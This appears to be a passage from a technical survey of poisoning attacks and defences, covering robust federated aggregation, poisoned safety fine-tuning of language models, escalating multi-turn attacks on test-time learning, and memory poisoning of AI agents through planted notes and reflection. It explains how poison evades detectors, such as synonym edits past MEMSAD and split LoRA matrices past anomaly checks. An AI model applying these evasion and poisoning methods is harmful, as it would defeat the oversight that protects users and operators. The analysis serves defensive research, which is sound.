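s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Krum scores each update gᵢ by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of attackers the defender wants to tolerate. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Krum ignores distant updates because, if every distance counted, some attackers could send extreme values to drag the centre of the group away, and another attacker could send an update at the new centre and be selected.

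Suppose five contributors send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 5.0 for one parameter, and the last is malicious. With f = 1, Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the update of 5.0 scores 28.2. Krum therefore returns 1.0, while the plain average is 1.86.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, which is 1.1 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest share β of the values and averages the rest:

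trimmed mean = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) × (sum of the remaining values)

With β = 0.2 it drops 0.8 and 5.0 and returns 1.17. The honest average is 1.08, so both rules come close.

Small errors in each parameter can still add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the total error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters under weak assumptions about the honest updates. For a model with a million parameters, that makes the error larger than that of the best known estimators by a factor of 1,000.

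Krum's guarantee also requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of attackers. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) has four participants, too few to meet this condition for even one attacker. Tolerating two would take seven. With four participants, the median and a 25% trimmed mean are also the same rule, because both average the two middle values.

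All of these rules rely on honest contributors being in the majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, instead had the server collect a small clean dataset of its own, often under 100 examples, and compute a reference update g₀ from it. Each contributor gets a trust score based on the angle between its update and the reference:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

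g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Suppose the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest update of (4, 3) gets a trust score of 0.96. A malicious update of (−30, −40) points the opposite way and gets 0. A malicious update of (50, 0) gets 0.6, and the server shortens it to (5, 0). Combining the honest update with the shortened one gives (4.4, 1.8), while a plain average of the two original updates would be (27, 1.5). The malicious update loses most of its influence but still gets 38% of the weight.

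In tests on handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 0.04, the same as without an attack, even when 60% of contributors colluded and knew how it worked. An attack tailored to Krum raised Krum's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage for any number of attackers. The proof assumes that the loss function is simpler than a neural network's and that all honest data comes from the same distribution as the server's.

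That last assumption may be the main practical obstacle. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) argues that a server can rarely know what its contributors' data looks like. If the server's examples all come from companies that buy steel, the flower buyer may get a low score because its data is different.

A high score is also weak evidence that a contributor is honest. If an attacker adds an equally large change at right angles to the reference update, the result still has a cosine of 0.71 with the reference, so the attacker could place a backdoor in parameters that the clean examples barely affect. FLTrust resisted the backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues tried, but that attack depends on greatly enlarging the malicious updates, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes.

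### A shift too small to stand out

An attacker can also keep every update within the normal range. Suppose 100 contributors report a value for one parameter. The 80 honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the 20 poisoned ones are all 0.8. The average is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

No poisoned update stands out, because 0.8 is only one standard deviation below the honest mean and about 13 honest updates will be lower. But the poisoned deviations add up over time because they are always in the same direction, while honest deviations tend to cancel out. After 50 such rounds, the parameter has moved 48 units instead of 50.

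Surprisingly, the robust rules lose more. The table assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution. Its last column gives results from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which tested an attack with the same proportions on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. In that test, 20% of participants were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation.

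| Rule | Result in the example | Loss after 50 rounds | Fall in accuracy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.96 | 2.0 | 28% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 at each end | 0.94 | 3.1 | not tested |
| Median | 0.94 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Mean of the 60 values nearest the median | 0.90 | 5.1 | 45% |
| Krum, with many parameters | 0.80 | 10.0 | 66% |

The trimmed mean drops the 20 highest values, which are all honest, and the 20 lowest, which include about 13 honest ones, so most of the poisoned values stay in. Krum does worst because honest updates differ from each other by chance in every parameter, while the poisoned updates are identical. Over many parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 0.08 per parameter (twice 0.2²). A poisoned update is just as far from an honest one (0.2² for the shift plus 0.2² for the honest variation), but its distance to the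 other poisoned updates is zero. It therefore scores 59 × 0.08 = 4.7 per parameter, compared with 78 × 0.08 = 6.2 for an honest update, and Krum picks the update with the lowest score.

This doesn't contradict Krum's proof, which also requires honest updates to agree closely. With 100 contributors and 20 attackers, the standard deviation would have to be below about 1/36 of the mean. That limit is 0.028 here, and the actual standard deviation is 0.2.

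The accuracy figures are relative to 59.6%, the model's accuracy without an attack, so accuracy under Krum fell to about 20%. Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor that responded to a bright square in the corner of an image, with 24% of participants malicious and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations. The backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of images with the square under the three robust rules they tested, and on 7% under plain averaging. In another run, which used handwritten digits and larger shifts, it worked every time under plain averaging.

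Going back to plain averaging isn't safe either. If the 20 attackers sent −1,000 instead of 0.8, the average would be −199, while the median would still be 0.94. The robust rules limit the damage, and the small-shift attack does about as much damage as they allow. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a standard class of learning problems, no rule can guarantee an error much below the malicious share multiplied by the spread of honest updates. In the example, that product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the plain average's error under the small-shift attack.

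Keeping scores from past rounds would give the server more evidence. Over 50 rounds, an honest contributor's average would be about 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.03, so an average of 0.8 would stand out. This works only if the same contributors return each round and have similar data. Ten companies would meet the first condition but probably not the second, since the flower buyer differs from the rest every round. In a network of phones, the server may never receive two updates from the same phone. The server could also look for near-identical updates as a sign of false identities, though attackers can add noise to make their updates differ.

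Other attacks exploit the same weakness. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, partly because researchers had tended to test each defence in isolation against a few attacks. One attack makes the malicious update as harmful as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Another copies an honest contributor's update, which gives that contributor's data several times its proper influence. No score based on a single update could identify the copy, because it is identical to an honest update.

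### How many contributors can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that most of these attacks are unrealistic because they need so many malicious participants. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of contributors were malicious, and defences assumed up to 50%. On a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% is 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into those phones, avoid Android's abuse detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed, and anyone able to do that could make more money from bank fraud.

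Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who can rewrite the updates themselves. They then measured how much accuracy a model loses at these levels when the server uses plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of contributors | Rewritten updates, 0.01% of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
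| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. That seems right for corrupted data, but the last column shows losses of 9 or 10 percentage points on two of the three tasks. Elsewhere, they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial product. Their case is stronger once the server adds a basic defence. With 1% of contributors malicious, most settings lost less than one point under existing robust rules, and capping the length of each update worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

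Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR10 with varied honest data and no attack, Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy, while plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% and the median reached 84.2%. Krum uses a single contributor's update, so it discards what everyone else learned.

The small-shift example supports their point about numbers. With 0.1% of contributors malicious instead of 20%, the average loses 0.01 units over 50 rounds instead of 2.0. But the argument covers only attacks on general accuracy, and a backdoor doesn't have to lower accuracy. The argument also assumes that the operator already prevents attackers from creating fake accounts in bulk. In a group of ten companies, two dishonest ones already make 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such companies have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software, and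 they found that corrupted data had no effect on accuracy in groups of this kind, even under plain averaging. For language models, however, a group may care more about safe behaviour than about accuracy.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how malicious contributors affect the safety of a jointly trained model, using Llama3.1-8B. Honest contributors fine-tuned it on ordinary chats, while malicious ones followed the same procedure with harmful question-and-answer pairs. A language-model judge then scored the safety of the combined model's responses to harmful requests out of 100. When the contributors' updates were simply averaged, the score was 75.8 with no malicious contributors, 20.8 when 20% were malicious and 14.8 when 30% were. A common measure of chat quality did not fall, so testing only for usefulness would not have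 revealed the loss of safety.

At 30%, they compared several defences:

| Method | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 |
| Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that Krum selects | 20.6 |
| FLAME, an earlier backdoor defence | 18.5 |
| Probe on each training step | 76.4 |
| Probe on a separate "shadow" copy | 77.1 |

The older rules barely helped. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the rules' assumption that honest updates lie close together, which does not hold for language-model fine-tuning. *FedDetox* (2026) similarly argues that backdoor updates can be so statistically close to honest ones that outlier detection misses them.

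The probe in the last two rows is a classifier that learns in advance what a harmful update looks like. The contributors use LoRA, whose added parameters form pairs of small matrices, A and B, with the product AB added to the model's weights. The server's operator first produces labelled examples of harmless and harmful fine-tuning. For each one, the probe takes the change x in the B matrices of the model's first layer and computes

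s = σ(aᵀx + c)

where σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and a and c are learned from the labelled examples. During federated training, contributors with high scores count for less in the average, and the server skips a round altogether if nearly everyone looks malicious.

This shows that an update can reveal what kind of data produced it. But the operator has to know roughly what kind of harm to expect, as with any score based on known harmful data. The probe also becomes less reliable as the shared model changes, so the step-by-step version freezes each contributor's weight after the early rounds. An informed attacker could behave well until then and keep full influence afterwards. The shadow version avoids this by having each contributor train a second copy just for inspection, but an attacker who controls their own software could train that copy on clean data.

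*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty that LoRA adds. Contributors submit A and B separately and servers check them separately, although only the product AB changes the model. Suppose the matrices were single numbers and honest contributors sent either A = 1 and B = 1 or A = −1 and B = −1, so that the product was always 1. An attacker who sends A = 1 and B = −1 uses only values that honest contributors also send, but the product is −1. Dong and colleagues built an attack on this principle and report that standard anomaly detectors missed it on three families of language model. A probe that reads only B would have the same problem. A server can compute the product before scoring it, but for a square matrix with 4,096 rows and LoRA matrices of width 16, the product contains 128 times as many numbers as A and B together.

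Measuring the finished model's behaviour may not reveal a narrower attack either. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studied poisoned data that misuses safety training to introduce bias, in a federated setup where each contributor had 500 examples. General helpfulness and safety scores trended downwards when 20% of contributors were malicious, which the paper attributes to the smaller share of honest and safety data. An attacker who succeeds with fewer contributors would cause a smaller drop, which would be harder to notice.

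*FedDetox* moves the check to the contributor's device, where the training examples are available, and cleans the data before training. This suits its intended case, in which people contribute toxic text without realising it, but a deliberate attacker could switch the check off.

### Models that learn during a conversation

Some systems use test-time learning, which trains a model on the text it receives while in use, usually to predict that text better. A chat service could do this after every message and keep the changes in a small LoRA adapter until the session ends. Each message would then be both a request and training data, so the user would control what the adapter is trained on.

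*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when that person is an attacker. The attacker starts with harmless messages and gradually approaches a harmful request, so that the model has already adapted to related text when the request arrives. The team ran 100 such conversations of 12 messages each on four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, both with and without learning. The final message was never used for training.

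Many of the attacks worked even without learning, because gradual escalation can mislead an ordinary chatbot too. Learning raised the success rate by 13 percentage points on average, and by 22 points when the attacker could sample ten answers to the final request. Most of the increase disappeared when the conversation stayed the same but the model learned from unrelated text, or from harmless text on the same subject. So the added risk came mainly from what the model learned, which a defender could look for in the messages or in the changes to the adapter.

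The team tried three checks on one of the models, Qwen3-8B. Two of them monitor the adapter, using a score from earlier work on test-time training. The service keeps 100 harmful requests, each with a sample answer that complies, and measures how much an update lowers the perplexity of each answer. The score is

d = (mean fall in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the falls)

A high value means the model has become consistently more inclined to give harmful answers. The published threshold for this model is 0.770. Feng and colleagues applied it first to the total change over a session, then to each successive update, flagging the session if any update exceeded the threshold. The third check runs a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, on each incoming message and does not use the adapter. For comparison, the team ran 400 benign sessions made from real users' messages.

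| Check | Attack sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total change, published threshold | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Successive updates, published threshold | 80% | 81% |
| Successive updates, threshold reset for at most 10% false positives | 6 of 50 | 6 of 200 |
| Screening each message before the final request | 100 of 100 | not reported |

The total-change check missed all 73 attacks that succeeded, probably because the adapter learns something narrow. When the team removed the conversation history and kept only the adapter, the model complied 8% of the time with the request it had been prepared for and 2.1% of the time with the other 99. The score d is badly suited to finding such a narrow change. If perplexity falls for one of the 100 sample answers and stays the same for the rest, d is 0.1 however large the fall is. About 38 answers would have to improve by the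 same amount for d to reach 0.770.

Scoring successive updates fails in a different way, because each session has eleven updates and a single high score is enough to flag it. If a benign update had a 14% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, 81% of benign sessions would be flagged. A check that flags attacks and ordinary use at the same rate does not help the operator tell them apart. Raising the threshold removed most false alarms but also nearly all detections.

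Screening flagged the first message at turn 6.56 on average. By then the adapter would already have learned from five or six messages, so the operator should discard it as well as stop further updates. This design discards the adapter automatically when the session ends. The classifier also has to run before each update, because a message screened afterwards has already changed the model.

The perfect detection rate calls for some caution because the attack conversations were not written to get past Qwen3Guard. Without a false-positive rate, it is also unclear how disruptive the screen would be. If it wrongly flagged 1% of benign messages, it would end about 10% of benign sessions of this length. An attacker could use milder wording, but that might also weaken the attack. Feng and colleagues tried two other kinds of multi-message attack that avoid openly harmful text until the end, and learning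 did not consistently make either more successful.

This attack is best checked for in the incoming message, before the model learns from it. The operator of a chat service can do this because it has the text. A federated server sees only the message's effect on the parameters, mixed with everything else the contributor's model learned. Screening for harmful content would still let through a polite message with a false account number.

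## Scoring what an agent writes to and reads from memory

A polite message with a false account number can do lasting harm even if no model is trained on it. If the purchasing assistant saves the number as a note, it can read the note back weeks later and pay the wrong account. The poison is ordinary text in a database and the model's parameters never change, so checks on model updates would find nothing.

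### How a note gets from one session to the next

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software supplies it again. That software is the agent's memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the memory after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of the session, including the request, the agent's actions, everything its tools returned and its reply. U is whatever procedure the system uses to write to memory. Some systems save the session more or less whole, while others have a language model extract facts from it or link it to older notes. Before the next session, the system searches the memory for entries relevant to the new request x and places them in front of the model:

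cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The search ρ often compares embeddings. Suppose an employee asks the assistant on Monday to summarise a forwarded email, which says that a supplier has changed banks. After the session, U saves the new account number in a note. On Friday someone asks the assistant to pay that supplier, and ρ retrieves the note because it resembles the request. By then the email is no longer in the model's context, and the note may not show that the number came from an email.

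Companies already try to plant notes in the memory of other people's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, found over 60 days among AI-related links in email traffic. The links typically sat behind a button offering an AI summary. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this prompt as if the user had typed it. All the prompts came from real businesses promoting themselves. Free tools now generate such links.

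These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The counts probably also miss subtler attempts. Every prompt contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft advises security teams to search for those words, but that search would not find a false fact in an attached document.

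### From a saved note to a wrong action

Yang and colleagues measured the steps between an attempted attack and its effect. They gave agents sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added one malicious instruction to a single tool result. The agents then continued with the remaining tasks. The team repeated this with five open-source memory systems.

They counted insertion as successful if any of the instruction reached memory, even reworded. Retrieval is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returned any of the instruction. They also recorded how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted. The table covers 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. For the last column, another language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system, using feedback from a separate test environment.

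| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Agent complied after retrieval | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

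The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the compliance rate. For Graphiti, 33.4% × 23.2% gives 7.8%. Graphiti stores the text of each session but returns only short facts extracted from it. In one inspected run, the stored text included the instruction word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. A scan of Graphiti's database would therefore find poison after almost every attack, although only 7.8% of later tasks were affected.

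In Mem0, optimisation helped more of the poison survive the writing step. In Letta, it raised retrieval only from 65% to 72% but raised compliance after retrieval from 24% to 64%, so most of the gain came from better wording.

Poison can also spread from one memory entry to others. Yang and colleagues call it "persistence" when an agent retrieves an original poisoned entry and "propagation" when it retrieves a later entry that picked up the poison. A later entry can pick up the poison when, for example, an agent follows a false instruction and then saves a record of having done so. In A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these later entries, and with optimised poison the share was 63%. Deleting the original entry would therefore often leave some of the poison behind.

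A memory full of harmless material weakens the attack. When the team first loaded about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation and then ran sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the attack affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. But a low rate per task can still affect many users. In Memora, the attack succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of these runs.

The attacks in this benchmark mostly asked for conspicuous actions, such as sending $10 to a particular account, which an agent can refuse. A false account number contains no request to refuse, and the agent only has to believe it, so attacks that plant false facts could well succeed more often than these instructions did.

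A defender can score a memory entry when the agent writes or retrieves it. A defender with no access to the memory can look for the entry's effects in the agent's actions.

### Scoring an entry before the agent saves it

A poisoned note is useless to the attacker unless the system retrieves it, so it has to resemble the requests the attacker wants to influence. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, turns this resemblance into a threat score. The detector keeps a list of recent user requests and computes, for a candidate entry c,

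s(c) = ½ × max cos(E(c), E(q)) + ½ × mean cos(E(c), E(q))

where E turns text into an embedding and both the maximum and the mean run over the requests q in the list. To calibrate the detector, the defender scores a set of clean entries (50 in the main tests) and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The system then refuses to save any entry with

s(c) > μ + κσ

Gowda sets κ to 2. If clean entries average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.40. A candidate with a similarity of 0.78 to its closest request and 0.20 on average scores 0.49, so the system rejects it.

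This score is useful because an attacker who lowers an entry's score should also make the entry less likely to be retrieved. For a version that uses only the maximum, Gowda proves that any small, continuous movement of the embedding that lowers the score also lowers the entry's similarity to its closest request, the similarity that gets it retrieved. The combined score above has this property only under an extra assumption.

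The proof offers less protection than it seems to, because retrieval depends on how an entry ranks against the others. A system that returns the five best matches does so even when all five are weak. Suppose the threshold for the maximum is 0.60 and no clean entry has a similarity above 0.50 to a certain request. The attacker can lower the poison's similarity from 0.78 to 0.55, and the poison will then pass the filter and still rank first in the results.

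Attackers also edit words rather than embeddings, and Gowda's Proposition 13 describes how the guarantee fails against such edits. If replacing a word with a synonym moves the embedding by at most ε, then r replacements change both the retrieval similarity and the threat score by at most rε. Many encoders learn to treat paraphrases as nearly identical, so ε is small. It was about 0.004 in the experiments, so five replacements would change either number by at most 0.02. An entry that scores slightly above the threshold can therefore fall below it and keep its place in the search results.

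Gowda tested this with an attacker who knew the detector's settings and replaced about four or five words in each entry with synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the poison got past the detector, with no loss of retrieval. The synonyms probably explain only part of this result, since a change of 0.02 can't bring an entry that scores far above the threshold below it. The detector had already missed most of the poison before any words were replaced. It caught 40% of the entries from MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary queries, and 20% from InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction. It caught none from AgentPoison, which relies on a trigger phrase in the user's request. Calibrating with requests that contained the trigger raised the AgentPoison figure to 100%, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger.

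The detector flagged no clean entries in these tests, which used a memory of 1,000 synthetic notes. It may wrongly flag real notes more often, because useful notes, like poisoned ones, resemble the requests they are retrieved for. For example, a note with a correct new account number would score much like one with a false number.

An extended version of the detector also compares patterns of letters, which synonyms do change. It caught 40% of the InjecMEM entries after the replacements, while the basic version caught none. Gowda caught all the poison in simulation by combining several checks, including one for a hidden statistical mark that approved software adds to legitimate entries. But an assistant that saves notes automatically could put the mark on a poisoned note, and Gowda reports that the mark fails in that case.

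The way a system writes to memory can strongly affect whether poisoned text gets through. AgentPoison's optimised text was never retrieved from Mem0, where a language model rewrites what it saves. Plain instructions survive rewriting much better, judging by the 61% insertion rate Yang and colleagues found for Mem0.

### Estimating what each retrieved entry will do

When an agent retrieves notes from memory, the defender knows what the agent is about to do and which notes it will read together. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to estimate how each note would change the agent's behaviour.

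A defender can find out directly by running the rest of the task twice. Suppose the purchasing assistant retrieves four notes before it pays an invoice. The defender saves the state at that point and lets the agent finish. The defender then restores the saved state, has a language model remove any suspicious instruction from one of the notes, and lets the agent finish again. If the second run pays a different account, that note caused the difference. Pan and colleagues record four yes-or-no results for each note: whether editing it changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation or rescued a failed task. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

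Making these comparisons during live use would require an extra run for every note, so the researchers make them in advance. They then train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four results from the task, the history so far and the retrieved notes. During live use, the note's threat score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. If the score reaches the threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol edits the note before the agent reads it.

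The table gives the accuracy of these predictions on three sets of memory attacks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The last column gives the result of the base-rate formula at a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Test set | Retrieved notes that caused harm or changed the action | AUROC | Caught at a 10% false-positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 67% | 31% |
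| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55% | 19% |

DriftGuard did better than any of the commercial language models that Pan and colleagues used to rank the same notes. The best, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 40% on MPBench. Still, most of DriftGuard's flags would be wrong at this setting, and poison would be much rarer in an ordinary user's memory than in these tests. A mistaken flag does less damage here than in most filters, because the system edits the note and tries to keep its harmless content.

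On the Mem2ActBench benchmark, DriftGuard reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack from 47–77% to 3–5%. The agent also completed far more of its legitimate tasks. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for A-MemGuard, the next most effective method in the comparison. About 80% of DriftGuard's added time was spent editing notes.

The thresholds in these tests were between 0.03 and 0.09, so a predicted risk of a few percent was enough to have a note edited. The score still seems to matter, because when the researchers set the threshold near zero and edited almost everything, the agent's success at its legitimate tasks collapsed.

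A more serious weakness is that the comparisons change only one note at a time. If the agent retrieves both a poisoned note and a copy of it, editing either one leaves the other in place, so the agent still pays the same false account and neither comparison shows an effect. This could happen often, since half of the retrievals that contained optimised poison in A-MEM included both an original entry and a descendant. An attacker could also plant duplicates deliberately. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training data doesn't capture interactions between notes.

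The score also measures a note's influence rather than whether it is false. A true note about a supplier's new bank should change where the payment goes. DriftGuard avoids penalising such notes only if the editing model can distinguish a suspicious instruction from a legitimate fact, and a well-written false note may look the same as a true one.

### Looking for poison in the action log

An operator who can't inspect the memory may still have a log of the agent's tool calls. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) originally claimed that poisoned memory leaves a recognisable signature in this log, but a later version reports that this claim was falsified for the detector used on its own.

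In the attack Leong studied, a malicious document led the agent to save a rule about copying emails to an outside address. In a later session, the agent had to look up that address in memory before sending the email. Leong therefore flagged every session in which the agent recalled a stored fact and then sent an email. This check alone had an AUROC of 0.956, and a classifier that used 19 features of the log reached 0.990. Leong argued that an attacker could not suppress this pattern without breaking the attack.

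The figures in the earlier version already gave reasons for doubt. All 2,520 sessions in its main dataset came from attack runs, so the classifier only had to separate successful attacks from those that the agent or a defence had stopped. Over half of the stopped attacks came from a set-up in which the agent had no tool for recalling facts, so the signature was unlikely to appear there. The reported rates also imply that about 60% of the stopped attacks involved no email. A classifier could therefore do well on this data largely by counting emails. That would explain why the AUROC stayed at 0.990 when Leong removed every feature related to recall, which Leong had presented as evidence of how deeply the attack marks the log.

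The number of sessions is misleading too. They came from 63 combinations of model and defence, each run 40 times at a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same every time. Judging by the counts, the attack either always succeeded or always failed in almost every combination. The main test put runs from the same combination in both the training and test data, so the classifier could probably score well by recognising near-copies. In a harder test, with one model left out of training at a time, the AUROC on the left-out model was 1.000 for six of the nine models but 0.750, 0.083 and 0.000 for the others.

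Ordinary work can produce the same pattern, for example when the purchasing assistant looks up a supplier's address and then writes to the supplier. On commercial models from OpenAI, the classifier caught 90% of attack sessions and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.4% of the flagged sessions would be attacks.

The rule also depends on memory lookups appearing in the log as tool calls. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software automatically added retrieved notes to the model's input, so a log of the agent's own tool calls would contain no lookups. Where lookups do appear, the log can still help to reconstruct an incident after another check has flagged it.

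### True entries that teach the wrong rule

Some agents review their past sessions and write general rules for themselves, a process called reflection. An attacker can exploit this to poison memory without making any false statements. In *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), an attacker submitted problems with correct solutions through ordinary conversation. Each solution used a method that works in an unusual case but fails in most others, and came with a warning of terrible consequences for not using it.

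In the purchasing example, a user might describe a supplier that really requires payment before delivery, and add that a late payment would have shut down a hospital. The assistant might then write itself a rule to pay every supplier before delivery. Each statement about that supplier could pass a fact check, because the harmful rule would come from the assistant and not the user.

The researchers tested this on school mathematics, medical questions and tool use. With GPT-4o as the agent, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91% to 40%. With the newer GPT-5.4 in the OpenClaw agent framework, accuracy fell from 99% to 29% in mathematics and from 93% to 69% in medicine. On the tool-use tasks, the GPT-4o agent still got 87% right but needed more than twice as many steps, which would raise its operator's costs.

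Wang and colleagues then added a language-model auditor, which checked user inputs and memory entries for harmful content, unsafe patterns, factual errors and faulty logic. On the mathematics problems, it cut the success rates of four earlier attacks from 46–98% to below 15%. The new attack's success rate fell only from 59% to 40%, because its poisoned entries contained few of the flaws the auditor checked for.

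The study also found that the attack depended heavily on the warnings, which is more encouraging for a defender. Without them, correct solutions to unusual problems succeeded as poison only 15% of the time in mathematics. A check for exaggerated consequences might therefore catch much of this poison. An attacker could use milder warnings, but these might be less effective.

The attack's effect also depended on the share of malicious cases in the reviewed batch. It was slight when they were a small part of the batch and strongest when they were all of it. An agent that learns from many users could limit how much any one person contributes to each review. This would help less with a personal assistant, or if one attacker controlled several accounts.

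Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent look for a wider range of cases before it adopts a new rule. In mathematics, it could solve a set of ordinary problems with and without the rule and reject the rule if accuracy fell. The purchasing assistant could apply "pay before delivery" to past orders from other suppliers and compare the result with those suppliers' contracts.

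## Limiting how far new data can move a model

The company can test the rule "pay before delivery" on past orders because someone can read it. Most of what a model learns from a month of data can't be read, so nobody can test it the same way. But the company can still limit how much a month of data can change the model, whatever that data looks like.

A step limit caps the movement in one round of training:

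‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖ ≤ δ

where wₜ is the list of the model's parameters after round t. A total limit caps the distance from a reference model w₀ that the company trusts:

‖wₜ − w₀‖ ≤ R

A damage bound is a proof that some measure of harm, such as an error rate, stays below a certain value whatever the attacker does within stated assumptions.

A limit on each retraining step still lets total drift grow, because steps in the same direction add up. With δ = 1 and monthly retraining, an attacker could move the model 24 units in two years. Changes from clean data in unrelated directions would mostly cancel, leaving the model about √24 ≈ 4.9 units from where it started. A total limit of 6 would therefore allow most of that legitimate drift and stop the attacker after six months. However, real business changes tend to continue in one direction, so a model trained on clean data can reach the limit too.

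Neither distance measures harm. A model six units from the reference might perform better than the reference, or it might contain a backdoor. To bound the damage, we need to know how moving away from the reference causes errors, which is much easier to work out for simple systems than for a language model.

### Dragging a detector's centre

A centroid detector, which security teams use to spot unusual network traffic, represents each input as a point and computes the mean c of past inputs. It accepts a new input x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, and then learns from the inputs it accepts. The acceptance rule also acts as a step limit, because a single point within r of c can move c only slightly.

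Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies well outside this radius. The attacker's best strategy is to place each poisoned point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the malicious input, and to repeat this as the centre moves. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii.

Nelson and Joseph analysed a detector that keeps every point in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave another proof and extended the analysis to detectors that forget. If the detector starts with n clean points, the i-th poisoned point is one of n + i, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up these movements gives

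D = 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

and therefore

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Each poisoned point makes the next one less effective, so the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to move the centre. With n = 10,000, moving the centre by 3 radii takes about 190,900 poisoned points.

A detector that never forgets is also slow to follow real changes in traffic. The simplest alternative is to store only the mean and give every new point the same weight:

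c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Now each poisoned point moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many came before it. After i poisoned points, the centre has moved D = i/n radii, so with n = 10,000, moving it 3 radii takes only 30,000 points.

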